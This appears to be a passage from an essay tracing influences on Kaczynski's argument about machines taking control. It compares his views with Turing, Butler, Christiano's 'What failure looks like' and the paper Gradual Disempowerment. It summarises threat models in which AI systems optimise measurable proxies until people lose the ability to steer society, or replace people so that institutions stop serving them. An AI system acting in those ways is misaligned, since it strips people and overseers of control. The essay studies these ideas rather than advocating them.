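Variants can show that one quotation descends from another, but they don't help when a writer makes a similar argument in new words. The best evidence of borrowing would then be an acknowledgment or, failing that, an unusual feature of the original, such as Kaczynski's comparison of switching off the machines to suicide, or his three kinds of elite in the same order. A general resemblance is weak evidence, because the idea that people may come to depend on machines is old. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Kaczynski also mentions Butler, as an early writer on technology that escapes human control. Two modern authors could therefore resemble each other because Butler influenced both.

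In "What failure looks like" (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, described people handing over decisions to machines in much the same way as in Kaczynski's passage. He argued that engineers can more easily train a system to pursue a goal they can measure, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, than the thing they really want. As such systems came to run more of society, they would pursue the measurable goals ever more effectively, and people would gradually lose the ability to steer society. Christiano's argument is about a different failure, because he supposes that the results only look better by the available measures, whereas Kaczynski assumes that they are better.

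In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if AI never suddenly seizes power. They say economies and states serve people fairly well partly because these institutions need workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve them. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need to listen to its citizens. Moravec had proposed that humanity retire comfortably in such a state.

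This argument overlaps with the passage, since Kaczynski also says in paragraph 174 that the masses will lose their importance when nobody needs their work. But it is closer to his later argument in *Anti-Tech Revolution* that organizations look after people only as long as they need them. Kulveit and his colleagues think governments and researchers might still prevent the loss of influence, and they suggest measuring it and strengthening human control over institutions. Kaczynski thought competition would defeat any such effort. The resemblance is not evidence that they took the argument from him, because anyone who asks why governments and companies now treat people tolerably well might reach the same answer.
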